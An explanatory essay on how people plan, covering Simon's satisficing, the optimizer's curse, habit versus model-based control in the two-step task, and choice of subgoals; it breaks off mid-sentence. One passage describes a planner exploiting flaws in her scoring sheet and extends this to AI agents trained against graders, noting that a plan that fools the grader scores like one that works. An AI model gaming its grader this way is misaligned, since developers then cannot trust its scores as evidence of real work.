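# How human planning combines habit, decomposition and selective evaluation, and what this says about AI agents

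## Why people cannot compare every plan

Planning is choosing what to do by working out in advance what different courses of action would lead to. People plan when they organise a trip, pick university courses, compare jobs or think a few moves ahead in chess. A problem that takes more than a handful of steps has far more possible plans than anyone could examine, yet people often get through such problems well enough, including ones they have never met before. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists who study planning all try to explain how people do this.

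### States, actions and the decision tree

A teacher moving to a city she does not know is always in some *state*, which includes where she lives, whether she has a job in the new city and how much of her savings is left. In each state she can take certain *actions*, such as accepting a job, signing a lease or waiting another week, and each action leads to a new state. Along the way she collects *rewards*, which are anything that counts for or against an outcome, so a good salary is a positive reward and a long commute is a negative one. A plan is a sequence of actions. Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which also include the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, since a landlord, for example, may turn her down.

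A *decision tree* is a diagram of every choice and the choices that follow it. Its breadth is the number of options at a step, and its depth is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Searching such a tree is the dominant way to model human planning, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. They also explain that nobody can search the whole tree, because K options at each of N steps produce K^N different sequences.

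A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has 10^10, or ten billion, possible sequences. A person who examined one every second, without sleeping, would need about 317 years. An eleventh step would increase that to about 3,170 years.

Brain recordings provide a rough check on the pace of one sequence a second. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a slow, step-by-step kind of mental simulation that takes about 800 milliseconds per state, and much faster runs of activity with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. It is not yet known whether the two kinds do different work in planning. At the slow pace, a ten-step plan takes eight seconds, so one a second is generous. The teacher could save effort by simulating steps shared by several plans only once, but the tree would still hold about 11 billion states, and visiting each of them once would take about 280 years at the slow pace and 14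 at the fastest. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would finish the ten-step problem in ten seconds but would need over three thousand years for a twenty-step problem.

The numbers grow like this because the steps depend on one another. If the teacher's choices did not affect each other, she could make each one separately, and ten choices among ten options would take only a hundred evaluations. But her job determines which districts are within reach, and her lease determines how soon she can move to another, so the value of an early choice depends on which options it leaves open later.

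A planner can greatly shrink the tree of possible plans by considering fewer options or fewer steps. With five options at each of ten steps, instead of ten, there are about 9.8 million sequences, which would take 113 days to check at one a second. With ten options but only five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, which would take a little over a day. Either cut may remove the best plan.

### Good enough as a stopping rule

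Early twentieth-century economic theory assumed that people could make all the calculations needed to choose the best option. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, spent much of his career arguing against that assumption. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he listed what the theory requires. People must know every alternative and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. They must also be certain how they value those consequences now and will value them later, and be able to compare very different consequences on one consistent scale. The teacher meets none of these requirements. She has not heard of most of the flats, cannot foresee what the neighbours will be like, does not know how she will feel about the commute after a year, and has no common scale for comparing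 salary with sea air.

Simon had set out his alternative more than twenty years earlier, in two papers published in 1955 and 1956. In the first, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity. His own evidence was also thin. He admitted that he was drawing on casual observation and common experience, and he allowed that the unconscious mind might be a better decision-maker than the conscious one. But he could show that a procedure requiring much less computation would work.

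In that procedure the chooser searches for options one at a time instead of starting with the full set. She begins with an *aspiration level*, an idea of how good an option she ought to be able to find, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon called this *satisficing*. With experience, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a person who starts with too high a level will eventually find something acceptable. If an option has several qualities that she cannot add up, she can set a level for each. Simon's example was a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. A job that meets her level for all four is satisfactory, so she does not have to decide how much prestige would make up for a worse climate.

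Accepting a good-enough option can be rational when a person cannot see all the options at once. Simon considered a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If he had offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time, he would take the $25,000. But offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each before he sees the next, so he needs a price at which to stop waiting.

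Simon derived the best such price. Each day the seller should refuse any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and he must accept whatever comes on the third day. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything less. If he follows this rule, he can expect $16,667 from the second day onwards. That is his acceptance price for the first day, when he should therefore accept only $20,000.

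The calculation is easy only because the seller in the example knows the probability of every future offer, which a real seller does not. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price up or down until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

Deciding when to stop comparing plans is itself a planning problem, so the same difficulty applies. One proposed rule is to search until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain, which the economist George Stigler worked out in 1961 for buying a second-hand car. Simon replied in his Nobel lecture that this rule requires people to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that is already too complicated for them to work out. He conceded that in the long run, a person whose aspiration level keeps adapting might choose as well as someone who had solved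 the search problem exactly. His claim was about which calculations people can carry out, and it left open how good their choices are. He used the term *bounded rationality* for choice that is sensible given what the chooser can know and compute.

Simon used chess to estimate how much work this approach can save. For two middle-game positions, he considered sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. The rules allow about 10^24 such sequences, assuming roughly thirty-two legal moves at every turn. He cut the number he had to examine to fewer than a hundred by looking for a good move instead of the best one, and by following each sequence only until the position was clearly won or clearly not. His estimate was rough and covered only two positions, and it does not establish how well he would have played them. It does show that a person may have to examine far fewer sequences than the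 rules allow.

Satisficing means accepting the first satisfactory option, so the choice depends on the order in which a person examines the options. Simon said he had no theory to predict that order, and he did not explain where the options come from. Later experiments have tested when people actually stop searching.

### What an option is worth and what the planner thinks of it

A person who stops searching once an option seems good enough is relying on her judgement, which can be wrong. An option's worth is how good it turns out to be, and the planner's *evaluation* is her estimate of that worth beforehand.

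In chess, every position is won, lost or drawn if both sides play perfectly from there on, but a player usually cannot tell which. Simon pointed out that the player instead works with categories such as clearly won, clearly lost, and won or perhaps drawn. His shortcut of looking for a clearly won position works only to the extent that positions that look clearly won really are, and only if enough of them are within reach.

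Outside games, people seldom have so clear a fact to judge a plan by, so they use substitutes. In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the recreation programme's purpose but argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar did for the programme as a whole. So the head of public works judged a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the head of recreation judged it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Simon found this pattern throughout human decision making. When people cannot connect a goal to particular actions, they judge the actions by a smaller goal that they can connect to them. He added that self-interest can influence which smaller goal they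 choose.

Likewise, the teacher cannot observe how happy she will be in a flat, so she looks at rent, floor area, distance from the school and photographs. She may not even know her own tastes yet, since, as Simon remarked, a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

### Two ways of going wrong

Suppose the teacher turns her criteria into a score out of a hundred, reads forty listings and takes the flat with the highest score, a 94. It proves to be dark, and smaller than a wide-angle lens had made it look. This is partly bad luck, but her scores are only estimates of how good each flat would be to live in, and flats she has overrated are more likely to reach the top of her list than flats she has underrated. The highest-rated option therefore tends to be overrated, which decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*. Satisficing does not remove the problem,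 because an overrated flat also clears a fixed bar more easily than it should.

A neighbour might use the same scoring sheet but want a high score for its own sake. She notices that the sheet counts cellar space as floor area, so she looks for flats with enormous cellars. When she suspects that the bar below a flat is loud at night, she visits only in the morning so that the noise won't lower the score. She is *exploiting an evaluation*, which means seeking plans because they score highly, errors included, rather than because of what they would bring about. As she gets better at searching, her flats become stranger, because any flaw in the sheet that raises the score is as useful to her as a real advantage.

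Suppose a teacher and her neighbour each score flats on a sheet, and a scoring mistake leads both to rent in the same building. When they learn of the mistake, the teacher corrects her sheet and looks again, while her neighbour leaves the mistake in place and looks for other flats that benefit from it. Choosing an overrated flat is therefore weak evidence that someone is exploiting a scoring mistake, because ordinary error often leads to the same choice. Better evidence would be that she looks for errors in her own judgement to take advantage of them, or leaves them uncorrected once she has found them.

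That raises the question of whether people really do solve new problems with many steps without exploiting their own evaluations, and if so, what about the way they plan allows this. It also raises the question of whether trained AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by choosing their own actions, would do the same. People and agents both have to cut the tree, since K^N plans are too many for computers to compare as well. But an agent can examine far more plans than a person, and each further plan is another chance to find one that its evaluation overrates. Developers also train agents against a *grader*, a scorer outside the planner such as a suite of tests, a human rater or a model that predicts human ratings. The teacher could correct her own sheet whenever she liked, but an agent in training usually cannot change the grader, and a plan that fools the grader gets the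 same score as a plan that works.

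## Habit: acting on values learned earlier

A month after the move, the teacher no longer plans her journey to school. She takes the tram because it has usually worked out well, without thinking through what every other route would lead to. Researchers who model such choices call this *model-free control*, or habit, which means choosing by stored values or tendencies learned from past outcomes, without simulating consequences. On her first morning in the city she had to use *model-based control*, simulating the consequences of her choices with a model of how the world responds. Much of the evidence on how people combine the two comes from one small gambling game, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

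### Two ways to value an action

The simplest model-free rule keeps one number for each action and corrects it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much each prediction error changes the stored value. Suppose the teacher scores each journey out of 100, the tram's stored value is 60 and her learning rate is 0.2. A journey worth 80 gives a prediction error of 20, so the stored value rises by 4, to 64. She can then forget the journey and what made it good.

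When a problem has several steps, the reward may come only at the end, and the early actions need some credit for it. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, use a standard version of the rule that handles this:

prediction error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value among the actions available in s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner multiplies the error by the learning rate and adds the result to Q(s, a). Because each update uses the stored value one step later, a bad outcome at the last step affects the stored value of the first step only after several repetitions.

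A model-based planner works the value out afresh when she needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

For every state the action might lead to, she adds the reward for getting there to the value of the best action from that state onwards, and weights the sum by the probability of ending up there. She calculates the Q on the right-hand side by applying the same formula one step later, and continues until the tree ends. Completing this search is impossible for long problems because K^N becomes too large. The advantage is that her answer changes as soon as she knows that a probability or reward has changed.

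### One trial of the two-step task

In most everyday situations both kinds of control lead to the same action, so an observer cannot tell which one a person is using. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to separate them, usually called the two-step task, in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*.

The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to, say, a pink screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. On whichever screen appears, the player chooses between two more symbols, each of which pays out a coin with its own probability. These payout probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. The probabilities of reaching each screen from A and B never change.

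Suppose a player thinks the best pink symbol pays 60% of the time and the best blue one 40%. Simulating each choice gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and B a value of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Suppose her stored values for A and B are also 0.54 and 0.46. She picks A, but a rare transition takes her to the blue screen, where she chooses the symbol she prefers and wins a coin. With a learning rate of 0.5, her value for that symbol rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

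| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods, before the trial | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Simulation, after the trial | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Stored value, after the trial | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Simulation now favours B, since the blue screen has improved and B usually leads to it. The stored values favour A more strongly than before, because she chose A and then won. The stored value here learns directly from the coin, though Daw and colleagues also allowed for learning from the value of the screen in between. Players' choices after a win that followed a rare transition can therefore help distinguish planning from habit, since a pure planner tends to switch and a player acting purely on habit tends to repeat the earlier choice.

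Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner, with two seconds for each choice. As a group, they used both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Individually, 14 of the 17 clearly showed the effect of winning, 10 clearly showed the planning effect, and only 7 clearly showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each player's choices follow a weighted average of the simulated and stored values. The median player gave 39% of the weight to the simulated values and 61% to the stored ones. With those weights, the values in the example above would be about 0.72 for A and 0.54 for B, so the median player would probably choose A again.

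In the brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a reward-related area deep in the brain, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. Many neuroscientists had thought it reflected only model-free prediction errors. The mixture differed between players in line with their choices. This fits poorly with the idea that the two systems are separate and interact only when a choice is due.

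### Planning that may be habit, and habit that may be planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulated players to show that a player can switch after an unusual win without planning, contrary to what the argument from rare transitions assumes. One of their programs never simulates a consequence and uses the last trial as a cue, much as a driver uses a traffic light. After a coin on the pink screen it chooses A, and after a coin on the blue screen it chooses B. When a screen gives no coin, it chooses the symbol that usually leads to the other screen. This works because a coin on the pink screen is some evidence that pink is currently giving coins often. A second program keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better and has a fixed choice for each. Both programs switch after a rare win, as a planner would.

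The cue-following program is fairly easy to detect, since only the previous trial affects its choices, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. The program that estimates which screen is better is harder to detect. Its choices look like a planner's even over several trials, and Akam and colleagues could separate the two only by fitting a full model of each to the data. These simulations show what habit could do in this game, but not whether people play that way. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence that people plan when experimenters explain the game's structure in advance, and suggest that the cleverer habits may matter more for animals or for players with a great deal of practice. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that small changes to the game's design can also make a purely model-free program produce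 the planning pattern.

Akam and colleagues also found that planning has no advantage over habit in the original game. With the best settings for each, their simulated planner won a coin on 55.7% of trials and their simulated habit learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Players who relied on habit therefore lost nothing, and the 61% may tell us little about what people do when planning helps. In a simplified version with a larger contrast between good and bad screens, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%.

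Players who seem habitual may instead be planning with a mistaken picture of the game. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners of this kind in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* One program planned on the false assumption that choosing a particular first symbol halves the value of the symbols on the next screen. Another learned faster after common transitions than after rare ones. Neither had any habits, but the standard analysis classed both as mixtures of planning and habit.

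They then replaced the instructions about abstract symbols and probabilities with a story, about magic carpets or spaceships, that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Among the 45 people who heard one of these stories, the median weight on simulated values was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 among Daw's players and 0.27 among 206 people who played the original game in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016). Some apparent habit remained. If it came from stored values, those values should belong to the particular symbol the player chose, but in the spaceship game a win affected later choices about equally whether the same symbols appeared or different ones with the same meaning.

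Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that well-instructed people show little, if any, simple model-free influence, and that many players misunderstand the game in important ways. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) similarly identified explicit knowledge of the game's structure as the main determinant of model-based action. But the stronger claim that habit nearly vanishes is doubtful. When researchers in Madrid repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 students and the same instructions, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free influence, and leaving out the students who misunderstood the game made no real difference.

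Everyone in this dispute measures habit as a stored value, but a habit might not contain one. Daw's players tended to repeat their previous first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. Some habits may be only a tendency like this, which grows stronger with repetition without any stored estimate of how good the action is. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that more extreme forms of habit exist than the stored values they model. Such a tendency can lead someone to a poor choice even if she hasn't overrated it.

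There is good evidence that people can plan two steps ahead when they understand a problem. The share of their choices that seems to rely on stored values varies with the instructions, so the game does not establish a fixed share of habit in human choice. It is also unclear how much of that share really comes from stored values.

### When to simulate and when to rely on the past

If people have both kinds of control, something has to determine which one they use on a given occasion, a process researchers call *arbitration*. In an earlier theory that Daw and colleagues summarise in their 2011 article, the brain relies more on whichever kind of control gives the more certain estimate. Early on, stored values are poor, because they rest on a few outcomes and are estimated partly from one another before any of them is accurate. A planner gets more from the same few experiences. With practice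 the stored values improve, while long simulations remain open to error, so the stored values eventually become more accurate than planning.

Another account is based on a trade-off between accuracy and time. Stored values take over once they are good enough that simulating is no longer worth the delay, even if simulation would be more accurate. Suppose the teacher's stored values favour the tram over the bus. If thinking the journey through would change her mind one morning in five, and improve the journey by ten points when it did, it would gain her two points on an average morning. If the lost time outweighs that gain, she does better to take the tram without thinking, even though thinking would make her choices more accurate.

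Both accounts explain why people shift from planning to habit with experience, and both predict a clean switch. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) proposes a gradual change instead. In its model, each further step of simulation is worth taking only if it could change the decision and improve the result enough to justify the time. As the stored values become more accurate, further steps are worth taking less often, so an experienced person still plans but looks less far ahead.

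Planning can also shape habits. Kuperwajs and colleagues report evidence that people simulate outcomes when they choose, when a reward arrives, and during rest between trials. They also describe proposals in which the habit system learns from these simulations as well as from real outcomes. Daw and colleagues suggested something similar. A habit could then store the result of earlier planning, and the teacher would be acting on conclusions she had reached weeks ago.

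### Simulating a few steps, then using a stored value

Keramati and colleagues proposed a way to use both kinds of control within a single decision, which they call *plan-until-habit*. The planner simulates d steps ahead, adds up the rewards she expects on the way, and then, instead of going further, adds the stored value of the best action in the state she has reached:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1) r_(d−1) + γ^d × stored value at step d

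When an action can lead to more than one state, she weights each state by its probability, as in full planning. The method is pure habit when d is zero and pure planning when d reaches the end of the problem. Most of the reduction in computation comes from stopping early, since three steps with ten options at each leave only 1,000 sequences to simulate.

The teacher's journey shows how the depth matters. She can take the tram to the station (normally 10 minutes) and then the metro (15 minutes), or a bus to the market (12 minutes) and then a connecting bus (18 minutes). Her stored estimates are therefore 25 minutes by tram and 30 by bus. One morning she reads that roadworks will add 8 minutes to the tram and that the connecting bus is not running, so she would have to walk from the market, which takes 25 minutes.

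| Steps simulated | Tram and metro | Bus by the market | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (stored) | 30 (stored) | Tram |
| 1 | 18 + 15 (stored) = 33 | 12 + 18 (stored) = 30 | Bus |
| 2 | 18 + 15 = 33 | 12 + 25 = 37 | Tram |

With no simulation she takes the tram, which happens to be right. With one step she allows for the roadworks but still uses the old figure for the connecting bus, so she chooses the route that takes 37 minutes. She needs two steps to use both notices. Deeper simulation is more accurate on average, but it can make a particular choice worse when it corrects one estimate and leaves another out of date. After one step she chooses the wrong route because the stored part of its estimate is too optimistic, which is a small example of the optimizer's curse.

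To find out whether people plan like this, Keramati and colleagues lengthened the two-step task to three stages. The first and second choices each led to a usual next state 70% of the time and to an unusual one 30% of the time. One of four final states held a point, which stayed there for about five trials before moving to another. The layout was such that two rare transitions in a row ended in a state that the same first choice usually leads towards. The three strategies then recommend different first choices after a win:

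| Transitions before the win | Full planning | One step, then stored value | Pure habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Someone who simulates only one step aims for the second-stage state she passed through when she last earned a point, and ignores how she got from that state to the point, whereas someone who plans every step aims for the final state.

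Thirty London students played, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 700 milliseconds. Both groups showed signs of full planning, and these were stronger in the group with more time. The hurried group relied on the one-step strategy more than the other group did after wins, but not after losses. Keramati and colleagues fitted models to the first choices and found that a mixture of full planning and the one-step strategy (plan-until-habit), without pure habit, described both groups best. The one-step strategy had more weight among the hurried players. Players who used stored values more at the first choice also used them more at the second.

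The experiment suggests that players used the stored value. No points were available at the first stage, so a player who stopped after one step without adding a stored value would have valued both first choices at zero and had no preference. Pruning, or dropping a branch without examining what lies beyond it, could not explain the pattern alone. Habitual choice of goals, in which people aim again at whatever goal last led to a reward, could not explain it alone either, because people would then have repeated their first choice after every win.

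Each group had only fifteen people, though, and the hurried players did 500 trials while the others did 350. Practice also shifts people towards stored values, so it may explain some of the difference. As in the two-step task, a player who misunderstands the transitions might also make choices that look like shallow planning. Time pressure is a plausible cause of shallower planning, but this experiment cannot rule out these other explanations.

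### What stored values cost when circumstances change

Psychologists have long tested for habit by changing what an action is worth without letting the animal learn of the change by taking the action. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and afterwards lets the animal press again without delivering any pellets. A model-based animal avoids the lever that produced that flavour. A model-free animal presses both levers equally, because nothing bad has ever followed a press. Akam and colleagues report that newly trained animals respond to the change, but that they can stop responding to it after extensive training under some conditions.

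The update rule shows roughly how long the adjustment takes once new experience arrives. Suppose the tram's stored value is 64, the bus's is 40, and a new timetable makes every tram journey worth only 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tram's value falls to 53.2 after one bad journey, 44.6 after two and 37.6 after three, so the teacher changes to the bus on the fourth day. If she had read the timetable and simulated the journey, she would have changed on the first day. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but it could also make her abandon a good route after one unlucky morning.

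A habit can take longer to adjust when the problem is further along the route. If the metro becomes slow, the stored value of taking it from the station falls first. Under the several-step rule, the value of taking the tram to the station falls only on later journeys, when it is updated from the metro's lower value.

Underestimates in stored values also last longer than overestimates. When the teacher overrates a route, she keeps taking it, and each disappointing journey lowers its value until she stops. This correction depends on her experience of each journey being a fair measure of how good it was. When she underrates a route, she doesn't take it, so she may never find out about the better bus unless she sometimes tries it anyway.

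Stored values also depend on past experience. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that a model-based planner can find good actions in a state she has never been in, while a model-free chooser relies on what happened in the same or similar states. On her first morning, the teacher had no stored value for any route in the city. But she had taken trams before, so she knew roughly what to expect once she was on one.

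## Breaking a problem into smaller ones

The teacher had never moved furniture to another city before, and her experience with trams did not help. She did not compare whole plans for the move either. She saw that her furniture was in the wrong place, knew that a van would fix that, and remembered that she had no van, so her next aim was to get one. The hire firm wanted a deposit, so she first had to find some cash.

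Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell called this method *means-ends analysis*. The planner compares her current state with the goal, picks an important difference between them, and looks for an action that usually reduces that kind of difference. If she cannot take the action yet, she treats whatever is missing as a *subgoal*, an intermediate state to aim at, and repeats the procedure until she finds an action she can take now. She needs some knowledge of which actions reduce which differences, but not a list of complete plans.

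The method goes wrong when a problem requires a step away from the goal. To get a sofa round a tight corner, the movers may have to pull it back into the room first. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, and sometimes has to take a disc off the peg where it must end up.

### What a halfway point saves

A problem with ten steps and three choices at each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences. Suppose the planner knows one state that a good plan passes through after five steps. She can then search separately for the best way to reach that state and the best way to continue from it. Each search covers 3^5, or 243, sequences, so she examines 486 in all, less than a hundredth of the total. If she knew a good state to aim for after every second step, she would have five searches of nine sequences each, or 45 sequences in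 all.

Splitting the problem saves work only if the planner can narrow down which intermediate state to aim for. If she had to try every state she could reach in five steps, she would have up to 243 candidates, each needing a further search of 243 sequences. That is up to 59,049 sequences, the same as a full search. But she doesn't need to know the exact state. At 486 sequences per candidate, she does less work than a full search as long as she has no more than 121 candidates.

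Larger problems allow several levels of subgoals. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) imagine someone in Cambridge who wants ice cream made only by one shop in Lugo, Spain. She thinks about a flight, then about a taxi to the airport, without planning each leg movement. Drawing on work in robotics, they calculate that in a problem with a billion states, a planner using nine well-chosen levels needs about 19 units of time and memory to find the first moves, compared with a billion for one that treats every state separately. This makes planning more efficient but does not shorten the journey itself.

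Badly chosen subgoals can be worse than none. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated a program that learned by trial and error to cross a grid of four rooms. When they gave it ready-made routines for reaching the doorways, it found the shortest path much sooner than a program without routines. When the routines led to the corners of the rooms instead, it learned much more slowly than the program without routines.

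### How people choose their subgoals

Researchers study this question using networks in which each point is a state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. *Bottleneck states*, such as doorways, connect parts of a network that have many links inside them and few between them. Three accounts explain why people might aim for such states, each based on a different idea of what a good subgoal does.

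For Solway and colleagues, the best way to divide up a set of problems is the one that makes their solutions easiest to find. Their score for a division is

score = settings that produce all the best solutions ÷ all possible settings

where a setting fixes one choice for every state, both in each task and in each reusable subtask. A higher score means fewer attempts, on average, before someone trying settings at random hits on the right one. Suppose the teacher has twenty errands that all begin with the same walk to the station, past four crossings with three ways on from each. If she works out each errand separately, she has to get 80 choices right on those walks. If she learns the walk once as a subtask, she has to get four choices right for the walk and one more for each errand, to use it, which makes 24. Extra subtasks have a price, because each one adds an option wherever she could start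 it.

In networks with clear bottlenecks, the highest-scoring division cuts the network at a bottleneck. To test whether people do the same, Solway and colleagues had forty people learn a town of ten places by memorising which three places adjoined each one. The town had two halves joined by a single link, but nobody saw a map. The participants then chose where to put a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. After allowing for chance, the two places at the ends of the link were 4.4 times as popular a first choice as the others.

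Three smaller experiments did not mention bus stops. Ten people asked to name any one place on the shortest route between two others tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 people were quicker to confirm that a place lay on the route when it was at the border between two regions. The third experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, where the best division groups the puzzle's states by the position of the largest disc. In it, 35 people were given problems with two equally short solutions. Seventeen mostly took the solution that crossed fewer borders, and seven mostly took the other.

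Tomov and colleagues suggest that people assume the world comes in clusters and work out from experience what the clusters are. Their model gives each possible set of clusters H a probability after the data D:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

The prior, P(H), is higher for medium-sized clusters than for one huge cluster or a separate cluster for every state. The likelihood, P(D | H), is higher when most links fall inside clusters, when most trips start and end in the same cluster, and when states in a cluster have similar rewards. The planner then chooses a route from cluster to cluster and fills in the steps as she goes. She uses only one link between any two clusters, which makes planning quick but can make her miss a shortcut.

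This account implies that people's trips affect how they divide up a network, even one without bottlenecks. In one experiment, 87 people travelled on a subway with ten stations in a ring. Many of their practice trips ran from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 or from 10 to 7, which should make people group stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10. They then had to go from 6 to 1, which takes five stops either way. The route through station 5 crosses one border between groups, and the route through station 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards station 5.

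Rewards had a similar but weaker effect. Tomov and colleagues showed 174 people a ring of gold mines in which groups of neighbouring mines paid the same amount, then sent them to the only mine that would pay on that trip. Both routes were equally long, but 102 people took the one that crossed fewer borders between areas of different pay.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, start from the effort of planning itself. They score each stage of a journey, from a state s to a subgoal z, and then the journey as a whole:

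R(s, z) = −(expected steps from s to z) − (expected search time)

V(s) = the highest value of R(s, z) + V(z) over the available subgoals z, including the goal

V is zero at the goal, and the best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average V over all the journeys a person might have to make. Suppose the teacher could walk straight to a clinic in 10 steps but would have to consider 40 states to find the way. That route scores −50. Going by the station takes 12 steps, but she would have to consider only 20 states, so it scores −32. The station route is better because it adds only two steps and leaves her 20 fewer states to consider.

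On this account, the best subgoals depend on how the person searches. Correa and colleagues simulated one program that explores outwards from the start and remembers every state it has visited. They also simulated iterative deepening, which tries every path up to a certain length, then starts again with a longer limit, and remembers only the current path. A subgoal halfway across a grid reduced the work for both programs. It added work for a program that wandered at random, which often reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

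### Testing the accounts against each other

All three accounts predict the doorway as the subgoal in a network with an obvious bottleneck, so the bus-stop experiment cannot distinguish between them. Correa and colleagues therefore compared them on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight states. Their predictions differ when the bottleneck is one state instead of a link between two. A border between groups runs between states, so researchers have to decide which state beside it counts as the subgoal. The clustering model also tends to cut as few links as possible, so it can draw the border somewhere other than the bottleneck. In networks with no obvious division, the clustering model spreads its predictions over many states, while the planning-cost account with iterative deepening predicts states that are close to all the others.

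The experiment that followed used 30 of these networks and 806 people, after excluding those who had taken very inefficient routes. Each person made 30 long journeys between icons arranged in a circle, seeing only the links from the current icon. Short journeys in between ensured that the places people visited most were not also the ones the theory predicted as subgoals. Afterwards, people answered questions about their subgoals. The table shows how much better than random guessing each account predicted their answers to the most direct question, using a likelihood-ratio statistic (higher is better).

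| Account of subgoal choice | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| How often a state lies on shortest routes (betweenness) | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, with iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, with search outwards from the start | 4,413 |
| Easiest solutions to find (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 |
| Clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited a state | 3,223 |
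| Planning cost, with random wandering | 687 |

Of the three theories, the idea that people choose subgoals to reduce the work of planning best matched participants' choices, provided the planner searches systematically. But a simple rule of thumb, choosing the state that lies on the most shortest routes, matched them better. It gives much the same subgoals as minimising the work of planning, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as an approximation. People must be using some shortcut, because finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more work than solving the problem without them. Participants are unlikely to have counted the shortest routes exactly, since that would require finding the best route between every pair of states, and how they estimated the count is unknown.

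These results depend on people's reports of their own subgoals. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would have set them unprompted. The reports were only modestly related to behaviour. When several routes were equally short, people took one that passed through their reported subgoal 75% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked among the shortest routes at random. The comparison of models also treated every journey as equally likely, so it could not test the clustering model's explanation of how frequent trips and rewards change the groups. The three accounts could each be partly right. Someone might infer clusters from experience and still prefer, among the borders she knows, the one that makes planning easiest.

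*Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) moved from networks to a building task, in which people copied towers out of virtual blocks that they could not move after placing them. An early block could leave a gap that no remaining block would fit. The researchers first measured how long people took to plan a section of a tower, and compared these times with the number of states a search program had to consider. In 66% of pairs of equal-sized sections, the one that was harder for the program also took people longer. When people were then offered a choice of such sections, they used the difference in difficulty to choose between them. Their choices were also consistent with considering how hard the rest of the tower would be afterwards, which matters because an easy first section can make the tower harder or impossible to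 finish.

### Leaving details out

Subgoals shorten each search, but a planner can also simplify what she searches through. Newell and Simon's theory assumed that a chess player has the whole board in mind and saves effort by examining few sequences of moves. A player can also consider only the handful of pieces that matter for her attack. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture of a problem a *construal*, and give it a value:

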